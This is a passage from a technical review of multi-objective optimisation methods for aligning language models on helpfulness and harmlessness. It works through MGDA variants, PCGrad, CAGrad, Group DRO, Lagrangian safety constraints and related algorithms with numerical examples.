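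An objective's gradient shrinks as the objective approaches its minimum. Suppose the first objective is nearly solved and its gradient is $(0.01,0)$, while $g_2$ is unchanged. MGDA puts 99.8% of the weight on the first objective, and the improvement in each loss per unit of step size drops from 0.5 to about 0.00007. The second objective still has a large gradient and plenty of room to improve, but MGDA improves it no faster than the first. Li and colleagues prove the equal-pace property and give this imbalance as a reason for changing the algorithm.

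With fixed weights under DPO, easy objectives tend to lose influence as their gradients shrink, whereas MGDA gives them more weight.

### Rescaling the gradients

Li and colleagues' repair is gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), which divides each gradient by a power of its own length before solving the minimum-norm problem:

$$\tilde g_i=\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p},\qquad \alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde g_i\Big\|,\qquad d=\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde g_i.$$

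With $p=1$, every rescaled gradient has length 1. With $p=2$, long gradients become short and short gradients become long. The update still improves every objective, and objectives with positive weight now improve in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$. In the example, the second objective improves 3.6 times as fast as the first for $p=1$ and 13 times as fast for $p=2$.

With two objectives and $p=1$, $\alpha$ is (0.5, 0.5) at every step, whatever the angle between the rescaled gradients, because the shortest combination of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint. The method then adapts only by dividing each gradient by its length. However, the update rule for helpfulness and harmlessness in Li and colleagues' appendix multiplies the original losses by the $\alpha$ values without rescaling. Taken literally, that rule with $p=1$ is the same as equal fixed weights. The rule in the main text applies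 $\alpha$ to the rescaled gradients, and the guarantee of improving every objective holds only for that version.

Unit-length gradients also discard information, because a nearly solved objective and a barely started one get vectors of the same length. Vári-Kakas and colleagues therefore divide by the loss in their algorithm MGDA-Decoupled:

$$c=\arg\min_{c}\Big\|\sum_i c_i\frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|,\qquad d=\sum_i c_i g_i,$$

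where the coefficients $c_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The ratio $\mathcal{L}_i/\|g_i\|$ is a rough estimate of the distance to the objective's minimum: it is how far the parameters would have to move for the loss to reach zero if the slope stayed the same. The minimum-norm problem puts more weight on shorter vectors, so an objective with a large estimated distance gets a large coefficient.

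Near a minimum where the loss is zero, the loss typically shrinks with the square of the distance to the minimum, while the gradient shrinks with the distance. The rescaled gradient therefore grows as the objective approaches its minimum, so the objective's weight falls and the stall disappears. This requires the lowest possible loss to be about zero. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair, no policy can bring the expected DPO loss below about 0.50. Near that floor the gradient vanishes but the loss does not, so the rescaled gradient vanishes too and the objective again receives almost all the weight, as in plain MGDA.

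The method is called "decoupled" because it applies the coefficients to the original gradients. Vári-Kakas and colleagues call the result a shared descent direction, but this is guaranteed only if the same vectors are used to compute the coefficients and to form the update. With the two example gradients and losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the coefficients are 0.56 and 0.44, and the update $(-0.32,1.32)$ makes the first objective worse. That may be acceptable, since the first objective's loss is already low, but it means the method doesn't strictly avoid conflict.

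Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate the differences on a problem with two parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\theta_1^2+(\theta_2-1)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_2=20\Big[\exp\!\big((\|\theta\|^2-1)^2\big)-1\Big].$$

The first loss is a round bowl with its minimum at $(0,1)$. The second is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 and rises steeply on either side, so $(0,1)$ minimises both. At the starting point $(0.8,-0.2)$, the losses are nearly equal, at 2.08 and 2.16, but the second gradient is about eight times as long. All the methods used the Adam optimiser, which scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. The table lists the number of steps each method took to come within 0.01 of the optimum.

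| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 319 |
| GroupDRO (raises the weight of objectives with high losses) | 823 |
| Equal fixed weights | 1,201 |
| MGDA | did not arrive |

Equal weights and GroupDRO followed the steep second gradient to the circle and then moved slowly along it. Scaling the gradients to unit length caused a zigzag, because the second objective kept its full influence even when it was almost solved. MGDA stalled at the circle because the second gradient is zero there, which makes every point on it Pareto stationary, although only $(0,1)$ is Pareto optimal. The two objectives have the same best point, so the final model involves no trade-off and the comparison measures only speed. Helpfulness and harmlessness rarely share an optimum.

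### Projecting out the conflict

Yu and colleagues alter the gradients one pair at a time. Their algorithm PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, leaves two gradients alone if their inner product is zero or positive. If it is negative, the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j.$$

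In the example, $g_1$ becomes $(0.69,0.46)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(0,3)$, which are at right angles to the original $g_2$ and $g_1$ respectively. Their average, $(0.35,1.73)$, improves both objectives. With three or more objectives, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order, because the result depends on the order. A later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed, so the update is no longer certain to improve every objective.

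Although PCGrad looks quite unlike MGDA, it has a close relative among the rescaled versions. For two conflicting gradients, its update is proportional to

$$\Big(1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|^2}\Big)g_1+\Big(1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_2\|^2}\Big)g_2,$$

and working through GAPO with $p=2$ gives the same direction. Both make the objectives improve in proportion to the squares of their gradients' lengths.

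Yu and colleagues prove two theorems about pairs of objectives. The first assumes that the losses are convex and that the gradient of their sum changes at a rate of at most $L$. With a step size of at most $1/L$, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the sum or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy. But the two gradients are exactly opposed at every Pareto stationary point where both are non-zero, so the second outcome covers the whole interior of the Pareto front.

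The other theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than an ordinary step. The gradients must conflict strongly and differ in length, the curvature must be high, and the step size must be at least $2/(\ell-\xi L)$, where $\ell\le L$ is a lower bound on the curvature and $\xi\ge0$ depends on the two gradients. That threshold is never below $2/L$, twice the largest step size the convergence theorem allows, so the two guarantees never apply to the same step size. PCGrad's proven advantage is therefore over an ordinary step large enough to overshoot.

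### Searching near an average

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) keeps MGDA's goal of maximising the worst improvement but limits the search. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, require the update to lie within a ball around the average gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d\;\min_i\;\langle g_i,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

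The same change of order as for MGDA reduces this to a problem in $m$ weights, and the update is

$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|},\qquad w=\arg\min_w\;\langle g_w,g_0\rangle+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|.$$

With $c=0$, the method is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as $c$ grows without limit, its direction approaches MGDA's. In the example, the average gradient is $(-0.5,1.5)$, and the correction points entirely along $g_1$ for every $c$ below 1. The correction is large enough to improve the first objective only if $c$ exceeds about 0.32. Below that, the first objective still gets worse, but more slowly than under equal weights.

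The next table shows the update each method produces from the two example gradients, with every update scaled to length 1. MGDA-Decoupled again uses losses of 0.2 and 0.6.

| Method | Share of weight on objective 1 | Improvement in objective 1 | Improvement in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | −0.32 | 3.48 |
| MGDA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.70 |
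| GAPO, $p=2$, and PCGrad | 0.72 | 0.20 | 2.55 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | 0.72 | 0.19 | 2.56 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 0.56 | −0.24 | 3.39 |

If $c$ is below 1, the correction is shorter than the average gradient and can't cancel it, so a small enough step lowers the average loss. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable fixed step size, the gradient of the average loss then goes to zero. CAGrad therefore stops only where gradient descent with equal weights could also stop. If the losses are convex, as DPO losses are for a tabular policy, both methods approach the same minimum value of the average loss and differ only in the path they take to it.

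For a neural network, the optimizer's path can affect the result, because the average loss has many stationary points and training often ends before reaching any of them. Liu and colleagues show this on a two-parameter problem with a steep, curved valley. From two of five starting points, gradient descent with Adam got stuck bouncing between the valley's walls, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto set from all five. MGDA and PCGrad stopped at different points of the set depending on where they started, but CAGrad continued to the minimum of the average loss.

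### RACO's clipped correction

Chen and colleagues adapted CAGrad to language models in a method they call RACO, for reward-free alignment for conflicted objectives. It works on DPO losses and replaces the plain average with weights $w$ that the user chooses. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_ig_i$.
2. Solve CAGrad's problem around $g_0$ to get correction weights $p_i$.
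3. Clip each of them to the user's weight, $\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i)$.
4. Update along $g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G/\|\tilde G\|$, where $\tilde G=\sum_i\tilde p_ig_i$. If $\tilde G$ is zero, use $g_0$ alone.

Clipping addresses a problem that arises when a user gives an objective a small weight, such as 0.05. The weighted gradient mostly ignores that objective, so it tends to have the worst improvement, and CAGrad's correction then concentrates on it. The more the user favours one objective, the harder the correction can push towards the other, and noisy gradients in a very large parameter space make that push less reliable. The clipped weights no longer sum to one, but the last part of the step restores the correction to its full length, so clipping changes only its direction. With two objectives, clipping therefore has no effect if CAGrad puts all the correction weight on one of them.

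Chen and colleagues give a small example with two prompts, where the two objectives always prefer opposite responses and the user weights are 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad's correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so its correction points partly against the weighted gradient, with a cosine of −0.46. Clipping lowers the first correction weight to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.31, which raises the cosine to 0.98.

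| | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Fixed weights, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Clipped, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Fixed weights, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The first clipped step worsens the low-weight objective even more than a fixed-weight step does, whereas the first CAGrad step improves both objectives. Clipping gives up improving both objectives together to follow the user's weights more closely. After 100 steps, the clipped method has a lower weighted loss than CAGrad, but fixed weights have the lowest, at 0.20. To two decimal places, that is the minimum possible in this problem, and the other two methods are still approaching it.

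The convergence theorem for the clipped method explains why it has the same destination as fixed weights. Write $\mathcal{L}_w$ for the user-weighted loss, and let $\ell_w$ limit how fast its gradient can change. For a step size $\eta\le1/\ell_w$ and $c<1$, any point the algorithm settles at is a stationary point of $\mathcal{L}_w$, and so also Pareto stationary. The theorem also limits how long this can take. To reach a model at which the squared length of the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_w$ is no more than $\varepsilon$, the number of steps the algorithm needs is at most about

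$$\frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

The proof uses only that the correction has length at most $c\|g_0\|$. It would also work for a correction in a random direction, so the theorem shows that the correction doesn't prevent convergence, but not that it helps. The bound is tightest at $c=0$, which is ordinary training with fixed weights. Chen and colleagues used $c=0.4$ for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, which raises the bound by 19%, and $c=0.8$ for the Qwen and Gemma base models, which nearly triples it.

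A second theorem compares the clipped and unclipped versions for two objectives. Clipping never reduces the guaranteed one-step fall in $\mathcal{L}_w$, and it increases that fall whenever it changes the correction's direction. This is because clipping moves the ratio of the correction weights towards the ratio of the user's weights, which turns the correction towards $g_0$. The theorem does not compare either version with fixed weights.

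Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this analysis. The proofs assume exact gradients, but the algorithm runs on random minibatches. The proofs also give no guarantees about new data or about how many preference pairs a given trade-off requires. Any advantage over fixed weights on held-out prompts therefore has to be shown experimentally.

### How a user can state a trade-off

MGDA stops at the first Pareto stationary point it reaches, which depends on the starting model and the path of training. An extreme case is a single preference pair with opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Every degree of preference between the two responses is Pareto optimal, because any change that lowers one DPO loss raises the other. At the reference policy, the two gradients cancel when each is weighted 0.5, so MGDA never takes a step. Fixed weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness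 would move the policy to an 80% implicit preference for the more helpful response, and RACO with the same weights would end there too.

Multiplying a loss by a constant is a poor way to express a preference in MGDA. MGDA equalises the improvements in the scaled losses, so if the developer doubles one objective's loss, that objective improves only half as fast as the other. In GAPO with $p=1$, the constant cancels out.

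MGDA-Decoupled doesn't take preferences as input either, but it has a built-in preference for equal DPO losses, a trade-off that a developer would not necessarily choose. Where two gradients are exactly opposed, its coefficients make each objective's contribution to the update proportional to that objective's loss. The update therefore reduces the higher loss, and the model moves along the Pareto front until the losses are equal.

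Li and colleagues offer a version of GAPO for user preferences, P-GAPO, which drops the minimum-norm problem and adds up unit-length gradients with the user's weights $\lambda_i$:

$$d=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}.$$

These weights behave differently from weights on losses. On the pair with opposite labels, the unit-length gradients are $+1$ and $-1$ whatever the policy, so any $\lambda$ above 0.5 for helpfulness keeps pushing the policy towards the helpful response. Choosing 0.8 instead of 0.6 only gets it to the same endpoint faster. More generally, vectors of length 1 can't cancel if one of them has more than half the weight, so with exact gradients the favoured objective would keep improving until it reached its own optimum. Li and colleagues still obtained different trade-offs from four weightings, probably because training was short and its gradients were noisy.

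A user can also specify the ratio of the final losses. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) looks for a Pareto optimal model at which $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1=\dots=\lambda_m\mathcal{L}_m$, so an objective with a larger weight must have a smaller loss. The method lets some losses rise, but never the largest weighted one. If no point on the front has the required ratio, it accepts the nearest. On the pair with opposite labels, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to losses of 0.32 and 1.29, which correspond to a 72% preference for the more helpful response, compared with 80% under a weighted sum. The same weights can therefore produce noticeably different models under different methods, so a fair comparison has to cover whole fronts.

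### Backward passes and memory

Training with fixed weights computes the gradient in one backward pass through the summed loss, whereas conflict-avoiding methods need a backward pass for each objective. Sener and Koltun estimate that this roughly multiplies training time by the number of tasks, but their estimate assumes that all tasks share the same inputs. If the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs come from different conversations, as in HH-RLHF, training has to process both batches anyway, and the extra work is mainly keeping the gradients separate.

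Finding the weights takes little computation by comparison, because the solver needs only the $m\times m$ table of inner products between gradients. It starts from equal weights. In each round, it finds the gradient that has the smallest inner product with the current combination and moves the combination towards that gradient using the two-gradient formula. Vári-Kakas and colleagues allowed at most 20 rounds per step and found the overhead negligible with four objectives.

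Memory is a bigger obstacle for large models. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so gradients for four objectives take 56. Li and colleagues avoid this by using only the last layer's gradients, but this weakens the guarantee, because the gradients of two objectives can align in the last layer and conflict elsewhere in the network.

Sener and Koltun found another shortcut, which replaces the gradients for the shared parameters with gradients for the representation those parameters compute, so one backward pass serves all tasks. It requires a shared encoder followed by a separate decoder for each task, but a language model trained with DPO has no separate decoders. Liu and colleagues instead treat a random subset of tasks individually and group the rest together. On robot-control benchmarks, this ran about twice as fast as PCGrad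 with 10 tasks and about five times as fast with 50, but the time saved is small with two to four preference objectives.

Smaller batches would reduce the computation needed for each step, but they make the weights less accurate. In their work on the three-way trade-off, Chen and colleagues point out that MGDA's weights are biased when computed from noisy minibatch gradients, which also biases the update direction.

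## Weights adjusted from losses, rewards or constraints

Conflict-avoiding methods compute every objective's gradient and look for an update that improves them all. Developers can also adjust the weights using simpler signals, such as the current losses or how far the model is from meeting a safety threshold. These signal-based methods allow an update to make one objective worse when the signal gives more weight to another. Most of them don't need a separate gradient for each objective, so they use little more compute than fixed weights.

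### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest loss instead of an average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed their version for classifiers that fail on rare groups of examples, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. With objectives in place of groups, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\max_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_w\sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

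because the largest of several numbers is also their largest weighted average. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the model and a multiplicative update of the weights:

$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_j}}.$$

Vári-Kakas and colleagues applied this rule to DPO losses with $\eta=0.1$. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness start with equal weights, and one training step lowers the helpfulness loss from 0.40 to 0.38 and the harmlessness loss from 0.70 to 0.66.

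| Step | Losses | Factors $e^{\eta\mathcal{L}}$ | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.70 | 1.041, 1.073 | 0.493, 0.507 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.66 | 1.039, 1.068 | 0.486, 0.514 |

Each step changes the weights only slightly, but the logarithm of their ratio changes by $\eta$ times the running sum of the loss differences, so 100 steps with a loss difference of 0.3 would raise the weight on harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.95. The weights stop changing when the losses are equal or when one objective has almost all the weight.

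Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the largest loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, but developers normally deploy those from the last step.

They also prove that when the losses are convex, some fixed weighting has the same solution. For example, with losses $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta-1)^2$, the larger loss is smallest at $\theta=2/3$, and minimising the weighted sum with fixed weights of 2/3 on the first loss and 1/3 on the second gives the same $\theta$. Their counterexample for non-convex losses works like the earlier three-model example.

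An objective can have a high loss without being neglected, because disagreement between annotators limits how low the DPO loss can go. If this limit is high for harmlessness, Group DRO will keep shifting weight from helpfulness to harmlessness until the helpfulness loss rises to the same level or harmlessness has nearly all the weight.

The opposite problem arises when a model can fit all its training data, because changing the weights has little effect once every training loss is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which blond men were the rarest group. With standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted almost every training example and scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. A much stronger penalty on large parameters stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly,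 and Group DRO then reached 86.7% on the worst group, against 37.8% for ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried a fixed weighting that gave every group equal influence. After tuning, it scored 83.3% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. On a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the fixed weighting scored 64.8% and Group DRO 77.7%. They didn't search over other fixed weightings, so the gaps may partly reflect a poor choice of weights.

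Small groups tend to have larger generalisation gaps, so a further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ examples. This raised worst-group accuracy on the waterbird data from 84.6% to 90.5%. Applied to HH-RLHF, the correction would be 1.6 times as large for harmlessness as for helpfulness, because there are fewer harmlessness comparisons. Using it there extrapolates from classification, where the groups share one task and labels seldom contradict each other.

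### Smooth Tchebycheff

Group DRO's weights depend on the whole history of the losses. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation uses only their current values. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum in the Tchebycheff score with a soft version:

$$\mu\log\sum_i\exp\!\Big(\frac{u_i(\mathcal{L}_i-z_i)}{\mu}\Big),$$

where $u_i$ is the user's weight for objective $i$, $z_i$ is the best value its loss could take, and $\mu>0$ controls the smoothing. Differentiating this gives a weighted sum of gradients in which objective $i$ has the coefficient

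$$u_i\,\frac{\exp(u_i(\mathcal{L}_i-z_i)/\mu)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j(\mathcal{L}_j-z_j)/\mu)}.$$

With losses of 0.40 and 0.70, equal user weights and $z_i=0$, the second objective's share of the weight is 0.54 for $\mu=1$, 0.82 for $\mu=0.1$ and almost exactly 1 for $\mu=0.01$. A large $\mu$ therefore approximates a fixed weighted sum.

A small $\mu$ brings back the difficulties of the hard maximum, whose gradient jumps to another objective whenever a different loss becomes the largest. For convex losses, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps with the hard maximum and $1/\varepsilon$ with a suitably smoothed one. The smoothed score is at most $\mu\log m$ above the hard one.

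The score is a fixed function of the parameters, so ordinary convergence results for gradient descent apply, and the weights converge when the losses do. The resulting point is Pareto stationary and can lie in a non-convex part of the front, as with the hard maximum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends this to reinforcement learning and shows that, under certain conditions, minimising the smooth score can find every Pareto optimal policy.

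Reinforcement learning makes $\mu$ harder to choose, because the scale of the rewards and the best values seen so far change as the policy improves. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use a controller that gradually lowers $\mu$ during training and raises it again when the objectives' gradients conflict. They tested this on robots, including one that had to search an area while limiting its exposure, but not on language models.

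### GradNorm

GradNorm tries to make all objectives improve at similar rates. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed it for networks that perform several vision tasks at once. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Divide each loss by its initial value, then by the average of these ratios across objectives. The result, $r_i$, is above 1 for an objective that is improving more slowly than average.
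2. Measure the length $G_i$ of each weighted gradient $w_i\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$, usually only in the last layer the tasks share, and take the average length $\bar G$.
3. Move the weights by a gradient step that reduces $\sum_i|G_i-\bar G\,r_i^\alpha|$, treating the targets $\bar G\,r_i^\alpha$ as constants.
4. Rescale the weights so that their sum stays the same.

For instance, suppose two DPO losses both start at 0.693, and the first has fallen to 0.35 and the second to 0.63. Then $r$ is 0.71 for the first and 1.29 for the second. If the weighted gradients have lengths 2 and 1 and $\alpha=1.5$, the target lengths are about 0.91 and 2.19, so the first weight falls and the second rises. With $\alpha=0$, the targets are equal, and weights that meet them give the same direction as a sum of unit-length gradients.

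Chen and colleagues offer no convergence theorem, but the weights in their runs were stable and levelled off. They also report a weakness similar to Group DRO's. In a face-recognition experiment, two tasks stopped improving early, and Chen and colleagues warn that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks.

On a dataset of indoor scenes, GradNorm reduced the weight on depth estimation to less than 0.10 out of a total of 3. The training loss for depth was much higher than under equal weights, but the test error was about 5% lower. Chen and colleagues interpret this as regularisation, in which the low weight kept the network from overfitting the depth data.

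### A harmlessness threshold

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to choose a weight for harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this approach to preference training. It uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harmfulness. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the problem is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d,$$

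with the usual KL penalty. The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a weighted term, $\mathbb{E}[r-\lambda(c-d)]$. Training increases this quantity by changing the policy, while the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ moves the other way, rising when the average cost is above $d$ and falling when it is below. *Safe RLHF* divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, so helpfulness has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harmlessness has $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

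*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which adapts the method to models that also process images, writes the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost relative to the threshold, estimated from a moving average of the cost model's scores. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and an average cost 2 above the threshold, $\lambda$ rises to 1.22 and the weight on harmlessness from 0.50 to 0.55. The factor $\lambda_k$ on the right makes the multiplier slow to recover from small values. At $\lambda=0.01$, the same violation would raise it by only 0.2%.

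If the policy can represent any distribution over responses and at least one policy strictly satisfies the constraint, the constrained problem has an optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ and a solution, which is the best policy for the fixed reward $r-\lambda^*c$. Constrained training is therefore a way of finding the fixed weight that corresponds to a given threshold. That weight is zero if the most helpful policy already meets the constraint.

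The constraint applies only to the average cost. If 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets a threshold of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods with stricter constraints, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

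The multiplier rises while the cost is above the threshold, so it peaks just as the policy becomes safe enough. The policy then keeps moving towards excessive caution until the multiplier has fallen, and may then overshoot in the other direction. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, lists unstable oscillation and weak constraint satisfaction as common problems with Lagrangian methods.

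*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with the function $xy$, where one variable is updated to increase the function and the other to decrease it. The solution is $(0,0)$. If both variables take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the pair circles the solution and is 64% further away after 100 steps, although the average of its positions can still converge.

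Their second example is closer to preference training. A policy chooses between a helpful but unsafe response and a safe one, and the constraint allows the unsafe response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy also chooses it 30% of the time, and the KL coefficient is $\beta=0.05$. The optimal multiplier is 1, at which the two responses have equal combined rewards. The best policy for a multiplier of 0.9 would choose the unsafe response 76% of the time, and the best policy for 1.1 would choose it only 5% of the time. With such a weak KL penalty, small errors in the multiplier cause large changes in behaviour.

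Li, Ju and Shroff set both step sizes to 0.6, and standard updates failed to converge. If the policy and the multiplier are updated simultaneously, a linear approximation near the solution shows that oscillations die out when the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24, because the KL penalty then damps them faster than the multiplier updates amplify them.

At each step, their optimistic primal-dual method estimates where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then uses those estimates to update both from their original positions. Their language-model experiments use a simpler version in which the multiplier responds to $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gap between the constrained reward and its threshold. If the shortfall was 0.5 at the last step and is 0.3 now, the multiplier rises as if the shortfall were only 0.1, so its rise slows before the policy reaches the threshold.

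They prove that the last policy and multiplier converge to the solution at a geometric rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t)+\|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\le C\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

The convergence proof assumes exact updates over all possible policies, bounded rewards, a policy that satisfies every constraint by some margin, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. For policies with limited parameters and noisy updates, the paper proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The bound on the neighbourhood's size multiplies the error term by $2/(1-\rho)$, which is 200 when $\rho$ is 0.99. The theorem covers natural policy gradients, while the experiments use the clipped updates of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

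### MOPO: constraints on preferences

Multi-objective preference optimisation (MOPO) applies the same idea directly to preference pairs, without reward or cost models. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, choose a primary objective and maximise the probability that the policy's response beats a comparison response on it. For every other objective $k$, the corresponding probability must be at least $b_k$. Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which rises when the policy falls short. For given multipliers, the best policy is

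$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y)+\sum_k\lambda_kq_k(y)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $p(y)$ and $q_k(y)$ are the probabilities that $y$ wins on the primary objective and on objective $k$, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The algorithm trains the network to imitate this policy by giving each response in the dataset a corresponding weight.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on a finite dataset and still violate it on new prompts. MOPO therefore applies the constraint to a pessimistic estimate of $q_k$, which it computes by giving more weight to examples on which the policy does badly. Among the methods here, only MOPO and Sagawa and colleagues' correction for group size explicitly allow for error beyond the training data.

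In practice, the developer doesn't know suitable thresholds, so every $t_0$ steps MOPO resets each threshold to a fraction of the level the policy had reached earlier. It also replaces the reference policy with a recent version of the trained one. With a fraction of 0.9 and a win probability of 0.60, the new threshold is 0.54. If the win probability then drops to 0.54, the next threshold is about 0.49, so the thresholds can drift down as well as up. The convergence argument for a fixed constraint no longer applies, because these resets change the problem during training.

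Agnihotri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. On test prompts, MOPO had normalised rewards of 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, compared with 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08 for MODPO, which uses fixed weights. PARM, which takes the user's preferences as an input, scored higher than MOPO on harmlessness, at 0.23, but lower on the other two.

### Lu and colleagues' two algorithms

Lu and colleagues propose one algorithm for developers who have chosen weights and another for those who haven't. The first uses hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of models dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. It works as follows:

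1. Score the starting model on a validation set and store its scores in a buffer.
2. Sample answers to a batch of training prompts and combine their rewards with the developer's weights.
3. Multiply every combined reward by a factor $r_{\text{pareto}}$, which starts at 1, and update the policy.
4. Score the new policy on the validation set and compute $\Delta HV$, the hypervolume it adds to the buffer.
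5. Set $r_{\text{pareto}}=0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$ for the next step, and store the new scores if $\Delta HV$ is positive.

Suppose the buffer holds one model with scores (0.6, 0.5), which dominates an area of 0.30. A new model at (0.7, 0.6) adds 0.12, so the factor becomes 0.68. A model that adds nothing gets a factor of 0.5.

The factor multiplies all the rewards equally, so the relative weights never change, although Lu and colleagues call this weight adaptation. Under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the factor works like a step size that grows after progress on the validation set. Under standard GRPO it should have almost no effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any common factor. Any gain with GRPO would have to come from something else, such as random variation between runs.

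The second algorithm does change the relative weights. It begins with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Sample answers and compute the policy gradient $\nabla J_i$ of each objective, using only the network's middle layers to save computation.
2. Compute each objective's influence, $I_i=\langle\nabla J_i,\sum_k\nabla J_k\rangle$.
3. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$ and rescale the weights to sum to one.
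4. Combine the rewards with the new weights and update the policy.

Lu and colleagues derive the rule by finding the weights that would most increase the unweighted sum of all objectives at the next step. To first order, this increase is proportional to $\sum_iw_iI_i$. Maximising it alone would put all the weight on the objective with the largest influence, so they add a penalty, with strength $\mu$, for moving far from the previous weights.

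This can have the opposite effect to conflict avoidance. For the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,3)$ from the earlier example, the influences are −1 and 11. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$, one update changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.23 and 0.77, whereas MGDA would give the first objective 0.83. The algorithm also isn't neutral between objectives, because it optimises their unweighted sum and rescaling a reward changes the result.

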